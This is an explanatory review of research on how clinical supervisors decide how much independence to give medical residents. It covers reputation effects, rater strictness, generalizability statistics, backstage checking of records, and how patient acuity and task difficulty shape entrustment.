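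How well first impressions predict performance also depends on the outcome measured. An exam in communication partly tests whether a student makes a good impression, so first impressions unsurprisingly predict the result. They may be much worse at predicting whether a resident will notice a patient's blood pressure falling overnight.

Whether a supervisor should use a resident's reputation also depends on what the supervisor is judging. A rating of how well the resident handled one patient should reflect only what happened with that patient. But a supervisor deciding whether to leave the resident alone tonight would be foolish to ignore a colleague's warning that she missed two serious infections last month.

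If the warning also affects the rating, others may count it twice. In a hypothetical example, one resident in ten is unsafe for a certain task, and supervisors give bad reports to 70% of unsafe residents and 20% of safe ones. After one bad report, the chance that a resident is unsafe rises from 10% to 28%. After two independent bad reports, it is 58%. If the second supervisor repeats the first one's opinion, the chance is still 28%, but a committee that treats the reports as independent will believe it is 58%.

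### Ratings without a patient

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the experiments measured opinions of the resident but no risk taking. Humphrey-Murto's raters said whether they would have needed to be present, but none had to decide whether to stay or go home. A supervisor who overrates a resident on a ward may leave a patient with a doctor who cannot cope, and will have to answer for it, but raters watching a video faced no such risk. A bad report might make a supervisor unwilling to leave a resident unsupervised even if it did not change the rating of a performance.

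Humphrey-Murto and colleagues cite earlier research in which faculty described entrusting a resident with less after hearing something negative, even though they had never worked with the resident. In *Learner Handover*, a study by Humphrey-Murto, Lingard and colleagues based on interviews with 23 faculty members at two Canadian universities, handover served as a "self-defense mechanism" for supervisors who were unsure of a learner's competence and trustworthiness. Some also used these conversations to gossip or vent, so what the next supervisor hears may reflect a colleague's irritation as well as the facts.

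The interviews and the experiments are compatible, because the interviews concern supervision and the experiments concern scores. Real scores might not reveal the effect either, because supervisors' mini-CEX ratings of students they work with tend to be uniformly high, while raters in experiments use more of the scale. An attending could give a resident with a bad reputation the usual good mark and still refuse to let her work alone. But the interviews rely on what supervisors say they do and cannot show how much less independence such a resident gets.

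If supervisors do respond this way, a bad reputation can become self-fulfilling, because a resident with less responsibility learns more slowly and may come to fit the report. For *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021) explored this link by interviewing 21 pediatric residents about their first year. They started from the view that trust between supervisor and trainee affects how much the trainee participates and learns.

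A reputation can also seem accurate without any change in the resident's skill, because it affects how closely supervisors check the resident's work. One supervisor in Gumuchian and colleagues' *Learner handover* (2020) remarked that strong residents "tend to be let off easy" while those with difficulties attract more scrutiny. Suppose two residents each make a mistake in 5 of every 100 tasks. If a supervisor checks 20 tasks by the resident with the good reputation and 100 by the other, he can expect to find one mistake by the first and five by the second. Unless he allows for how much he checked, he will conclude that the warning about the second resident was right.

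Residents may change their behavior too. The University of Ottawa describes a survey of 29 medical learners, who often did not know what supervisors were passing on about them. Not knowing could make them fear the worst. A resident who suspects that her new attending has heard a bad report about her has more reason to hide her doubts from him.

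## How much depends on who is supervising

Supervisors who have heard nothing about a trainee can still watch the same performance and reach opposite decisions. In *Rater stringency and variability in entrustment decisions about anesthesiology residents* (Noseworthy, 2017), 32 attending anesthesiologists watched nine scripted simulations and decided in each whether to entrust the resident. They largely agreed in four scenarios and split about evenly in the other five.

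Some attendings were strict across scenarios and others were lenient. Researchers call them hawks and doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* traces the terms to clinical examinations, where hawks fail most candidates and doves pass most. Hawks and doves made up more than half of Noseworthy's attendings, so a program could not fix the inconsistency by removing a few extreme raters. In interviews, attendings described private checklists and behaviors they considered critical, such as the use of medical jargon. They also disagreed about which parts of a physician's role mattered most.

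Surgeons differ in a similar way. In *How reliable are single question workplace based assessments*, nine faculty members rated the same six videos for performance, entrustment and autonomy. Differences between the residents accounted for only 33% to 47% of the variation in ratings, depending on the scale.

Both studies were small, and the choice of performances affects how much raters disagree, since nearly everyone would trust a flawless resident and stop a dangerous one. To find out how much the supervisor matters in ordinary work, researchers need thousands of real ratings and a way to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict supervisor or a weak resident.

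### Dividing up the differences

A generalizability study does this by splitting the variation in ratings into parts called variance components, each due to one source. Suppose supervisors rate residents from 1 to 5 and the overall average is 3.0.

1. Average each resident's ratings across many supervisors. A resident who averages 3.5 is 0.5 above the rest.
2. Average each supervisor's ratings across many residents. One who averages 2.6 is strict by 0.4.
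3. Combine the two. This supervisor should give this resident about 3.1 (3.0 + 0.5 − 0.4). If he gives her 3.4 on average, the extra 0.3 belongs to the pairing. Perhaps he has seen her at her best, or perhaps he likes her.
4. Compare a single rating with what the pair usually produces. If he gives her a 3 today, the missing 0.4 is unexplained. The patient may have been difficult, or he may have been in a bad mood.

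The variance for each source is the average of the squares of these departures. Simple averages would be misleading because residents do not all work with the same supervisors, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate the variances for all the sources together.

*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ear, nose and throat training across Taiwan. The study analyzed 45,526 ratings that 448 faculty members gave 466 residents in 35 programs between August 2022 and May 2026. Each rating placed the resident on a five-level supervision scale after one piece of clinical work. The last column below is the square root of each variance, which gives the typical size of the effect in supervision levels.

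| Source of the difference | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 26.9% | 0.57 |
| Supervisor's general strictness | 10.8% | 0.36 |
| Pairing of resident and supervisor | 10.4% | 0.35 |
| Type of work | 4.2% | 0.22 |
| Supervisor's strictness about a type of work | 3.1% | 0.20 |
| Setting, such as clinic or operating room | 2.5% | 0.17 |
| Resident's strength in a type of work | 2.0% | 0.14 |
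| Unexplained | 40.1% | 0.69 |

The three sources that involve the supervisor add up to 24.3% of the variance, nearly as much as the resident's share. Differences between hospitals do not account for this. When Chen and colleagues added hospital to the model, it explained only about 2% of the variance, and the rest of the pattern hardly changed.

The resident's 26.9% reflects seniority as well as skill. The ratings covered residents in their third to seventh postgraduate years, and the national guidelines expect residents to rise from level 2 to level 5 in most types of work over that time. Among residents in the same year, the supervisor could therefore matter more than the resident.

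The unexplained 40.1% is also hard to interpret. The model had no term for time, so a resident's improvement over several years would count partly as unexplained variation. Harder cases lowered ratings by 0.34 levels on average, but adjusting for difficulty reduced the unexplained share only to 39.1%. No two supervisors rated the same piece of work, so there is no way to tell a resident's bad day from a supervisor's careless rating.

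### From one rating to thirty

Chen and colleagues used these components to project how reliable a resident's average rating would be. Their main measure, the Phi coefficient, is the share of variation in average ratings that reflects lasting differences between residents. It runs from 0 to 1, and they used 0.70 and 0.80 as reference points. The rows below for a single rating and a single supervisor are calculated from their published variances.

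| Ratings | Supervisors | Types of work | Settings | Phi | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A single rating is typically off by almost a whole level. A resident whose long-run average is 3, the level for indirect supervision, could easily receive a 2 or a 4.

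Thirty ratings from one supervisor are less dependable than ten from three. More ratings from the same person average out the effects of difficult patients and bad days, but not the supervisor's strictness or settled opinion of the resident. Even an unlimited number of ratings from one supervisor, across the same six types of work and four settings, would raise Phi to only about 0.54. Most Taiwanese residents had broader evidence, with a median of 87 ratings from nine supervisors. These dependability estimates apply to a resident's average across all types of work, and a good average does not show that the resident can manage a bleeding airway alone.

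Ratings of medical students can be much less dependable. Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, in *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, ran 77 analyses on 53,565 ratings from seven institutions. In 59 of them, differences between students accounted for less than 10% of the variance. Reaching a Phi of 0.70 took a median of 60 ratings, compared with 20 or fewer in Taiwan. Students in the same clinical year probably differ less than residents several years apart, so supervisors have smaller differences to detect. Using specially selected assessors or a different scale did not consistently make the ratings more dependable.

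In contrast, Lister, Jaffer and Lane, in *Implementation of core entrustable professional activities in the internal medicine clerkship*, found that five ratings from five supervisors were enough for a reliability of 0.80. Their coefficient measures how consistently students are ranked and ignores how strict each supervisor is in general. That is reasonable if every student has the same supervisors, because a strict supervisor then lowers everyone's score equally. When students have different supervisors, one student can score lower than another just by having stricter supervisors. The ten-rating portfolio in Taiwan has a reliability of 0.77 by the equivalent coefficient, compared with 0.65 when supervisors' strictness is taken into account.

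### Four styles of supervising

Ratings measure what supervisors think a trainee is ready for, but supervisors also differ in how they run a team. For Goldszmidt, Faden and colleagues (2015), in *Attending Physician Variability*, 24 attendings at two teaching centers in Ontario listened to a hypothetical case presentation and explained how they would respond if their own team had presented it. The researchers identified four styles:

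- **Direct care:** The attending worries about patient safety and delegates very little.
- **Empowerment:** The attending wants trainees to become progressively more independent, and uses teaching and oversight to keep care safe.
- **Mixed practice:** Patient care comes before teaching, and the attending adjusts to the trainees' competence and the number of patients.
- **Minimalist:** The attending trusts senior residents highly and leaves most of the patient care and the teaching to them.

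A senior resident could run the team under a minimalist attending one month and have little to decide under a direct-care attending the next, with no change in skill. Attendings rarely discussed their style with the team, so the resident might well take the closer supervision as criticism. The amount of independence is also better evidence about a resident under an attending who adjusts to competence than under one who delegates little to anyone, because the first steps back based on an opinion of that resident.

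The styles come from what attendings said about an imaginary case. Goldszmidt and colleagues recommend observing how supervisors develop and use them in practice.

### How experience changes a supervisor

In *How Supervisor Experience Influences Trust, Supervision, and Trainee Learning*, Sheu, Kogan and Hauer (2017) found differences related to supervisors' experience. They analyzed interviews with attendings and with second- and third-year residents, who supervise interns, then asked trainees in focus groups whether the resulting descriptions matched their own supervisors.

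Early supervisors focused on whether trainees had completed each task, and tended to supervise too much. They relied on rules and their own comfort more than on the particular trainee or situation. Developing supervisors adjusted their supervision to trainees' skills. Experienced supervisors, all of them attendings, considered a trainee's qualities and behavior as a whole and often gave considerable freedom. Supervisors' confidence in their own clinical judgment also affected how they supervised, which may help explain the caution of the new supervisors in Saudi Arabia.

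Trainees recognized all three descriptions and added a fourth, less common kind of supervisor, who gives them a lot of freedom whether or not he trusts them. They attributed this to the supervisor's lack of time or interest.

Sheu and colleagues compared supervisors at different stages but did not follow anyone over time. Experienced attendings may be more relaxed because they have learned whom to trust, because they trained when residents had more independence, or because cautious doctors are more likely to give up teaching. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, and they do not show that experienced supervisors judge trainees more accurately.

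### Measuring temperament

*Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* lists four influences on entrustment, including the teacher's underlying disposition, which resembles Mayer's propensity to trust. A lenient rating is poor evidence of this disposition, because the rater may instead have lower standards or dislike giving bad marks.

A better test would use a questionnaire to measure supervisors' propensity to trust, then compare their scores with how closely they supervise the same trainees. Researchers do not appear to have published such a study, but they have measured physicians' attitudes to risk. *Attitudes toward risk among emergency physicians and advanced practice clinicians in Massachusetts* found that clinicians over 50 reported less stress from uncertainty and less fear of malpractice than those aged 35 or younger. This fits the looser style of experienced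 supervisors, but the survey did not cover supervision.

Attitudes to risk seem to affect other clinical decisions. *Conservative or Cowboy* (Mathews, 2024) summarizes a study in which emergency physicians whose questionnaire answers showed more tolerance for risk admitted fewer patients to the hospital than projected. But individual physicians' tendency to admit was not consistent across medical conditions, so a supervisor's general attitude to risk may also be a poor guide to a particular decision. A physician who is comfortable sending a patient home on her own judgment might still be uneasy relying on a resident's.

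### When supervisors are right to differ

Some of the variation between supervisors is reasonable. An attending who manages difficult airways every week can let a resident attempt an intubation because she can rescue the patient if it fails. An attending who hasn't managed one in years should be more cautious with the same resident. Both decisions may be correct for the patient, but in a formal record of what the resident can do, the difference between them is an error because it depends on the attendings' skills, not the resident's.

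ICENet's *Bias or legitimate subjectivity in entrustment?* (2022), a blog post for medical educators, argues that supervisors should disregard feelings that have no bearing on whether the learner is ready, but that discarding all subjective judgment would lose useful information. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the variation in their ratings as simply a measurement failure, because performance depends on the patient, the setting and the people involved.

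The pairing of resident and supervisor accounts for 10.4% of the variance, but this figure doesn't separate a supervisor's relevant knowledge of a resident from personal affinity. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* found that raters' roles, a rough indicator of how much they worked directly with a trainee, explained part of the differences between their scores. A supervisor who has spent many nights on call with a resident may know something that her colleagues do not. Affinity may also matter. *Perceptions of resident operative autonomy* (Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, 2018) describes a study of 63 operations which suggested that surgeons may trust residents more when the two share personality traits.

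General strictness is easier to judge. This 10.8% should not affect a formal decision about a resident, because being assigned to hawks does not make her less competent. That holds even though both positions are defensible, since a hawk may be putting patients' interests first while a dove sympathizes with the trainee.

### Comparing entrustment with measured skill

If supervisors' disagreements reflect real knowledge of trainees, their decisions should match some independent measure of skill. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* (Basehore, Wang and colleagues, 2020) appears to show a close match, based on 4,217 evaluations of 353 third-year medical students. Averaged across each student's clinical placements, entrustment correlated with skill at 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the skill.

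But the same supervisors rated skill and entrustment on the same form, so a halo effect could have raised both. The correlations mainly show that supervisors' trust is consistent with their own opinion of a student's skill. Even so, the two ratings matched only loosely in the middle of the scale. Supervisors gave one of the top two ratings for note quality to 41% of the students whom they would let write patient notes only if someone double-checked everything. They may have had doubts about something other than skill, or thought that any student's notes needed checking.

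In *The critical role of direct observation in entrustment decisions* (Sibbald, Mansoor and colleagues, 2021), 16 faculty members judged 16 cardiology trainees whom they had known for an average of 1.7 years. Before a practical exam in 2019 or 2020, each examiner read the case at one station and predicted how much supervision each trainee would need. The examiner then watched each trainee handle the case and again rated how much supervision the trainee needed. The trainees also took a standardized written test of about 150 questions.

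| Basis of the entrustment rating | Correlation with written test, 2019 | Correlation with written test, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of training alone | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Past experience with the trainee | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Watching the trainee handle the case | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Watching trainees directly changed supervisors' ratings in 44% of cases. In 29%, it moved the trainee across the line between needing supervision and being able to manage alone, and ratings fell more often than they rose. If supervisors had relied on memory, they would therefore have left some trainees alone with cases they thought, after watching, those trainees could not manage.

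The correlations are less certain, because only 10 trainees took part in 2019 and 13 in 2020. Sibbald and colleagues report the two correlations for direct observation as significant, but with so few trainees neither would meet their strict threshold (P < .0025). In addition, the written test measures knowledge, so a supervisor who remembers that a trainee hides mistakes has good reason to give a lower rating than the test score would suggest. This would weaken the correlation but make the decision safer.

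Supervisors who agree with one another may still not be measuring the right thing. *The Reliability of Rater Variability* (2020) discusses a study in which raters agreed well about residents in simulations and fairly well about them in clinical practice, yet the two sets of ratings were unrelated. In *A Pilot Study of the Generalizability of Preclinical Entrustment Assessments* (2022), three faculty members each watched 18 students examine three actors playing patients. Ratings were much more dependable when the faculty member did not know the student (Phi of 0.75, against 0.27 when they did). But ratings by faculty who knew the student correlated more strongly with the student's scores on the actors' checklists (0.44 against 0.16). With only three raters, the difference may be peculiar to them, but it is a reason not to choose supervisors merely because they agree.

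## What observers saw on wards and in operating rooms

A supervisor's rating of a trainee doesn't show how the supervisor then acts. Kennedy and colleagues studied this through fieldwork before their interviews about trustworthiness. They followed 12 teaching teams at two Canadian academic hospitals, observing each for six three-hour periods over a month, during rounds, teaching sessions and night shifts. Team members knew that researchers were observing their work, but not that the study was about supervision, so attendings had less reason to supervise more carefully than usual.

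### Oversight and direct patient care

Kennedy and colleagues used the term "clinical oversight" for what supervisors do to keep patients safe, as distinct from activities such as formal teaching. They distinguished routine, responsive and backstage oversight. When a situation seems to exceed the trainee's competence, supervisors stop supervising and provide direct patient care as the patient's main physician.

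| Activity | What the supervisor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Monitors the trainee's work at planned times | Discusses each new patient on daily rounds |
| Responsive | Double-checks or adds to the trainee's work because something has caused concern | Repeats a physical examination |
| Direct patient care | Takes over some or all of the patient's treatment | Injects a drug when a patient's heart rate climbs |
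| Backstage | Checks without the trainee being directly aware of it | Reads the laboratory results on a computer |

The supervisor's involvement increases from routine oversight to direct patient care. Backstage oversight, unlike the other kinds, is hidden, and it can be a daily habit or a response to a particular worry.

Supervisors became more involved when a patient deteriorated, when a nurse or relative raised a concern, or when a trainee's account did not fit the other evidence. One team wanted to discharge a man with severe lung disease because he was up and going outside to smoke. But his blood gas results looked terrible, so the attending examined him again. Some supervisors also had lasting doubts about a particular trainee. One trusted a trainee's physical examinations so little that the supervisor constantly rechecked them or went in to watch.

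The drug injection in the table shows how quickly a patient can become too sick for a trainee to manage. While the team was examining a junior resident's patient, the patient's heart rate rose sharply. The attending briefly weighed the risks with the senior resident, then fetched and gave the drug without discussing the plan with the junior resident. Someone who recorded only that the attending had taken over could not tell whether the junior resident had done badly or the patient's condition had suddenly gone beyond what a junior doctor could handle.

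### Checking from backstage

Attendings in the fieldwork looked up test results and examined patients after the trainees had gone home from a night on call. One always rechecked the blood work in case something had been missed, not out of distrust. A supervisor can also ask the nurses how a patient is doing.

If Dr. Gardner had been able to open the feverish girl's record from home, she could have left Chad in charge while she followed the temperature readings and blood results. As long as they were reassuring, she would have said nothing, and Chad would have kept examining the girl and choosing tests, believing that the next step depended on him. If they had suggested meningitis, she could have phoned or driven in. Monitoring the record this way protects the patient only from mistakes that show up in it in time. If Chad had never checked for a stiff neck, she could not have learned from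 the record whether the girl had one.

Hidden checks can also give a supervisor better evidence of how a resident works alone. For example, the supervisor can see whether she follows up an abnormal result when she doesn't know that anyone else has seen it.

Electronic records have made such checks easy. Martin, Tulla and colleagues (2017), in *Attending Physician Remote Access of the Electronic Health Record*, surveyed and interviewed 45 attendings at the University of Chicago soon after they had supervised on the general medicine wards. Some took part after more than one rotation, which gave 59 sets of answers:

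- In 57, the attending had read patients' records while away from the team and the ward.
- In 55, the attending had used the records to confirm what residents reported.
- In 54, the attending had discovered information that residents had not adequately relayed.
- In 32, the attending had phoned the covering team from home to change a patient's care at once.

These figures count attendings who found something at least once, so they do not show how often residents leave information out. Only 15 of the 59 answers described such discoveries as frequent. Some of that information may have arrived after the resident last spoke to the attending.

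One attending would "trust but verify", checking at random and saying nothing if all was well. A resident who hears nothing cannot tell whether the attending approved of her plan or never looked at it. She may also never learn that an order was wrong if someone else fixes it overnight. Martin and colleagues did not establish to what extent attendings told residents about the changes they made.

### Is secretly checked autonomy real?

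A resident who discovers these checks might object that her independence was a pretense and that her supervisor deceived her.

One reply to the charge of pretense is that residents can be autonomous while supervised. Sawatsky (2022) draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation that defines autonomy as acting of one's own volition. By that definition, a resident who works out a plan and acts on it is autonomous even if an attending reads the chart afterwards. The evidence is mixed on whether closer supervision makes residents feel less autonomous. Sawatsky cites studies in which extra faculty supervision on a night rotation improved its educational quality without affecting residents' autonomy, and others in which closer supervision limited their sense of autonomy.

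But Sawatsky recommends open supervision, in which the supervisor acts as a coach who finds out what the resident needs, sets challenges and discusses decisions. An attending who silently reads the record leaves the resident free to choose, but offers none of that support.

The charge of deception is harder to answer. Close monitoring reduces the risk a supervisor accepts, so a resident who believes that nobody is checking overestimates how much her supervisor relies on her. This matters for her training because, as Gin and colleagues note, residents' understanding of a supervisor's trust can affect how they see their responsibilities. If backstage oversight motivates residents only because they don't know about it, one careless remark could remove the benefit and damage their trust in the supervisor.

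An attending could avoid the deception by telling the team on the first day that she reads the results most evenings. She would not have to announce each check, and residents would still have to decide first. Some attendings in Chicago considered how open to be with their teams about reading records remotely. *Learning Out of Hours*, a review of junior doctors' work at night and on weekends, cites a panel of residents and fellows who considered two-way communication an important part of progressive independence.

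Residents who know that someone may check their work might be more careful than they would be alone, which makes their good work weaker evidence that they can be trusted unsupervised. They might instead be less careful because they expect the attending to catch their mistakes. Nobody appears to have compared announced with unannounced checks, and Martin and colleagues did not ask residents for their views.

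### When supervision did not follow judgment

Kennedy's team described what supervisors did but did not trace how each action related to their opinion of the trainee. Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021), in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, traced this relationship in ten pairs of an attending and a senior resident on internal medicine wards at three hospitals in British Columbia. An observer followed the resident for up to seven hours on each of two days about a week apart. The attending and resident then separately discussed moments when the attending had stepped in or might have been expected to. For each of 37 incidents, the researchers worked out what had triggered the attending's response, how the attending judged the resident's competence, and whether supervision later changed.

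They found no consistent relationship between the trigger, the judgment and the response. Three of the pairs show how these came apart:

- One attending took the lead in a team meeting, handled the question of whether a patient was fit to drive, and offered to look after other patients while the resident was at a teaching session. The following week the attending treated a patient with a life-threatening condition and helped with decisions about a rare one. This looks like the record of a struggling trainee, but the attending called the resident "a very strong clinician". The reasons for helping included limited services over the coming weekend and a disease the resident might never have seen.
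- Another attending discovered that a resident working alone overnight had delayed important care. The attending's opinion of the resident fell, but the attending reported supervising no differently afterwards, and the observer saw no change.
- A third resident did not recognize the disease behind a set of abnormal laboratory results and asked for help. The attending thought slightly better of the resident for noticing that the pattern needed attention.

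The third case differs from the reports of the new supervisors in Saudi Arabia, who said they lost trust when trainees asked questions below the expected level. The type of question may explain the difference, because asking about an unusual disease reveals a smaller gap in knowledge than asking about a basic treatment.

Gilchrist and colleagues sought attendings known for adjusting supervision to the trainee, which should have made a link between judgment and supervision easier to find. But the residents had volunteered and were probably mostly competent. That would make a link harder to find, because if every resident can do the ordinary work of the ward, differences in supervision must come mainly from something other than the residents' ability. The researchers also observed each attending with only one resident, so the study can't show whether the same attending would have watched a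 weaker resident more closely.

Even with these limits, the cases cast doubt on using the level of supervision to measure trust. With the rating tool recommended in Canada, supervisors rate one piece of work afterward on a scale from having had to do it themselves to not having needed to be there. An attending who took over to save time might give a strong resident a low rating. Two attendings who checked from a distance might both answer that they had not needed to be there, even if one was impressed and the other was worried.

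Gilchrist and colleagues inferred this problem from the incidents and did not have attendings rate each one. A careful attending could also distinguish being present from being needed. But the form does not show which attendings made that distinction, so the researchers recommend recording why a supervisor stepped in.

### Trust in a role and help with a task

Interviews suggest one reason why a trusted resident might still get a lot of help. In *Supervising the senior medical resident* (Hatala, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2022), 19 physicians at three Canadian universities described supervising the resident who runs the ward team day to day. They regarded the resident's job as managerial, a basic version of their own. They assessed the resident closely at first, then gradually withdrew. They entrusted the resident with a certain scope of the role, such as how much of the team's work to direct,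 but they kept stepping in and out of individual tasks, whatever that scope was.

On this account, the attending who kept helping the "very strong clinician" was not withdrawing trust. This account also poses a problem for entrustable professional activities, which divide clinical work into separate units. A supervisor who judges a resident's fitness for the whole role may have no settled opinion about each unit, and the help given with one task may be weak evidence of that fitness.

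For *Beyond hands-on and hands-off* (2018), Gingerich, Daniels and colleagues asked 23 supervisors, whose reputations ranged from very involved to less involved, to describe a recent moment of supervision. Whatever their reputation, they all used similar oversight strategies and moved between close attention to detail and staying out of sight depending on the context. According to the researchers, supervisors become more hands-on when they feel personally responsible for the ward and step back when they feel that they share the responsibility. This sense of responsibility and the competing demands of patient care and teaching together produce four approaches, and one supervisor can move between them. Goldszmidt's four styles, which came from reactions to an imaginary case, may therefore describe attendings' preferences better than their day-to-day conduct.

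These supervisors also distinguished trusting a resident from entrusting one, and none granted senior residents complete entrustment. An attending who is responsible for every patient on the ward may think highly of a resident but still be unwilling to hand over the whole job. Hatala and Gingerich worked on both interview studies and the British Columbia observations, so the agreement among the three is not fully independent.

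### Six filmed hip replacements

For *Fingerprints of Teaching Interactions* (2021), Nieboer, Huiskes and colleagues filmed six residents in Groningen, the Netherlands, each replacing a hip under a different supervisor. They divided the operation into ten steps and counted the supervisor's interventions in each, using nine categories from an earlier study. The mildest was inspecting the work, followed by asking for information and giving an opinion. More restrictive interventions included suggesting or dictating the next decision, correcting or stopping the resident's hand, and taking over.

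| Supervisor | Resident's year in the six-year program | Interventions | Times the supervisor took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, orthopedic surgeon | 2 | 44 | 5, the last for good |
| B, orthopedic surgeon | 5 | About 160 | 7 |
| C, surgeon in first year after residency | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| D, senior resident | 5 | 135 | 1 |
| E, physician assistant | 4 | 44 | 3 |
| F, physician assistant | 6 | 50 | 3 |

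The totals can mislead. A and E both intervened 44 times, but A did so within 36 minutes, before taking over in the third step, while E did so over a complete 64-minute operation. Many interventions were also mild. For example, about two thirds of B's were ways of evaluating progress.

Residents' independence varied widely within a single operation. Supervisors B to F all tightened control in steps 4 to 6, when the resident prepares the hip socket, fixes the new cup in it and prepares the thigh bone, and mistakes are hard to undo. B ordered the resident to switch places in step 4 and redid the shaping of the socket, but later left the same resident to close the wound alone. B's opinion of the resident could hardly have changed that much in an hour and a half, so the task probably accounts for most of the change in control.

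The two fifth-year residents, under B and D, were also supervised more closely than the two fourth-years, under C and E. More senior residents therefore did not always get more independence, but with only six pairs the reason is unclear. D was only a year ahead of the resident he supervised and may have been less sure he could correct a mistake. The hospital also let physician assistants supervise only residents who had already shown sufficient progress, so E may have supervised less closely because someone else had already judged the resident ready.

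### What a camera adds to an interview

The films partly support what surgeons say about their decisions. Chen, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Resident Autonomy in the Operating Room*, studied how expert surgical teachers decide whether to take over a step. In the resulting model, as Nieboer and colleagues summarize it, surgeons monitor the resident continuously, reassess what the resident can handle when something in the performance prompts them to, and then decide how much to restrict the resident. The films show this moment-to-moment adjustment. But in the model the trigger is a sign of insufficient competence, whereas five supervisors became stricter at the same three steps with five different residents. Either the supervisors were responding to the danger of those steps or all five residents performed worse there, and we can't tell which from counts of interventions.

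Nieboer and Huiskes (2020), in *The regulation of learning in clinical environments*, argue that researchers should focus more on real-time interactions and less on people's perceptions of learning. Yet the attendings in British Columbia went to the bedside to support a resident, to check in with nurses, or because a patient was dying, and an observer would have had to ask which reason applied. *The Many Faces of Good Operating Room Supervision* (2025) therefore combined observation with asking. Researchers filmed 16 pairs of surgeons and residents at six Dutch hospitals. Right after the operation, each person independently picked three moments of good supervision and then explained the choices while watching the video. From these explanations, the researchers identified 13 kinds of behavior and six goals, with no fixed match between behaviors and goals.

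Interviews confirm that attendings do some checking that observers can easily miss. Attendings in Chicago told Choo and colleagues that they read test results before hearing a resident's account, and Kennedy's team recorded similar checks on the wards. Gilchrist and colleagues, who followed residents rather than attendings, acknowledge that they may have missed some backstage oversight. A hospital's log of who opened which record could show how often attendings check, but researchers would still have to ask them whether they checked out of worry about the resident or the patient.

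## How the patient, the task and the workload change the decision

Attendings usually supervise a resident more closely when the patient is sicker or the task is harder, even if they trust the resident. When the unit is busy, they often leave even residents they doubt with less supervision.

### How sick the patient is

In *Bridging the gap: a five stage approach* (Kwan, Crampton and colleagues, 2016), 12 supervisors at a Sydney emergency department described how they would supervise first-year doctors seeing an adult with chest pain or an elderly patient after a fall. They gave a doctor more freedom as they got to know the doctor's work. But if the patient was unstable or critically ill, they supervised closely or took control, however well they knew the doctor.

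Intensive care specialists described a similar rule in *Entrustment Decision Making in the Intensive Care Unit* (Conroy, McCallister and Gustin, 2024), a study based on interviews with ten attendings at one US hospital during or just after a period on duty. One attending would come in at night almost automatically for certain patients, including pregnant women, people with asthma and anyone about to go on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. This attending had in effect decided to come in before knowing which trainee was on duty.

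A vignette experiment supports these accounts. *Faculty Decision Making in Ad Hoc Entrustment of Pediatric Critical Care Fellows* (2025) gave 178 US faculty members 16 short cases that varied in how sick the child was, the task, the fellow's level of training, and the relationship between fellow and supervisor. The child's condition, the task and the relationship each affected how much supervision the faculty chose, and the researchers found no interaction between them. A sicker child therefore seems to have mattered about as much with a familiar fellow as with a stranger. The researchers decided which fellow treated which child, so the effect can't come from weaker fellows having sicker patients. The faculty were cautious overall, rating 61% of the cases as needing direct supervision or as suitable only for observation.

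Families can also lead attendings to step in, even when the patient is no sicker than others. In the focus groups for *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, attendings and residents said that overly concerned parents, possible complaints, or end-of-life conversations could reduce a resident's independence. In 18 interviews at a pediatric emergency department, supervisors said parents' preferences influenced who did a procedure. They also admitted leaving out details of a trusted resident's inexperience when talking to families, so that the resident could get the practice.

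That omission may help explain a result from another pediatric emergency department. In *Block versus Longitudinal Scheduling of Emergency Medicine Residents' Rotation*, 29 of 31 attendings said the patient's condition affected how much autonomy they gave, but only one named parental consent. Parents who don't know a resident is inexperienced have little reason to object.

### How hard the task is, and whether a mistake can be undone

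Chief residents, who are in their final year of surgical training, have more independence in some operations than in others. The figures below, from *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, are the percentages of evaluations in which attendings judged that the resident had meaningful autonomy and performed competently.

| Operation | Meaningful autonomy | Competent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeve gastrectomy (removing part of the stomach for weight loss) | 60.4% | 48.6% |
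| Fundoplication (wrapping the stomach around the esophagus to stop reflux) | 55.3% | 47.4% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Gastric bypass | 35.1% | 27.1% |
| Heller myotomy (cutting a tight muscle at the end of the esophagus) | 26.4% | 17.4% |

These residents were all at the same stage of training, so seniority cannot explain the differences. But the figures in the two columns fall together, so surgeons may have kept control of the harder operations either because of the danger or because the residents did them less well.

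A larger set of ratings has the same ambiguity. In it, 424 supervising surgeons recorded how much autonomy they gave 487 general surgery residents in 7,297 operations at 14 training programs. The best predictor of autonomy was how well the resident performed in that operation. The supervising surgeon's usual practice came second, and the resident's year of training and the difficulty of the case each added less. Together the four accounted for 54% of the variation in autonomy.

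Difficulty may matter more than its small contribution suggests. A hard case makes a resident perform worse, so some of the effect of difficulty is counted in the analysis as an effect of performance. The link with performance may also be inflated. The surgeons who rated performance had also decided how much to let the resident do, and a resident has less chance to perform well when the surgeon takes over. The patient's general health and the surgeon's schedule were not among the four predictors, so they may account for some of the remaining 46%.

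A task's difficulty is also distinct from whether its mistakes can be undone. An injection is easy to give but can't be taken back if the drug was wrong, while a doctor can revise a difficult diagnosis the next morning. One emergency physician was willing to let residents back up and try again when "I know that I can probably get them out of it". In the filmed hip replacements, supervisors likewise tightened control at the steps where mistakes are hard to undo. But the large surgical datasets record difficulty or complexity rather than reversibility, so the evidence that reversibility itself matters is so far limited to a few remarks and six films.

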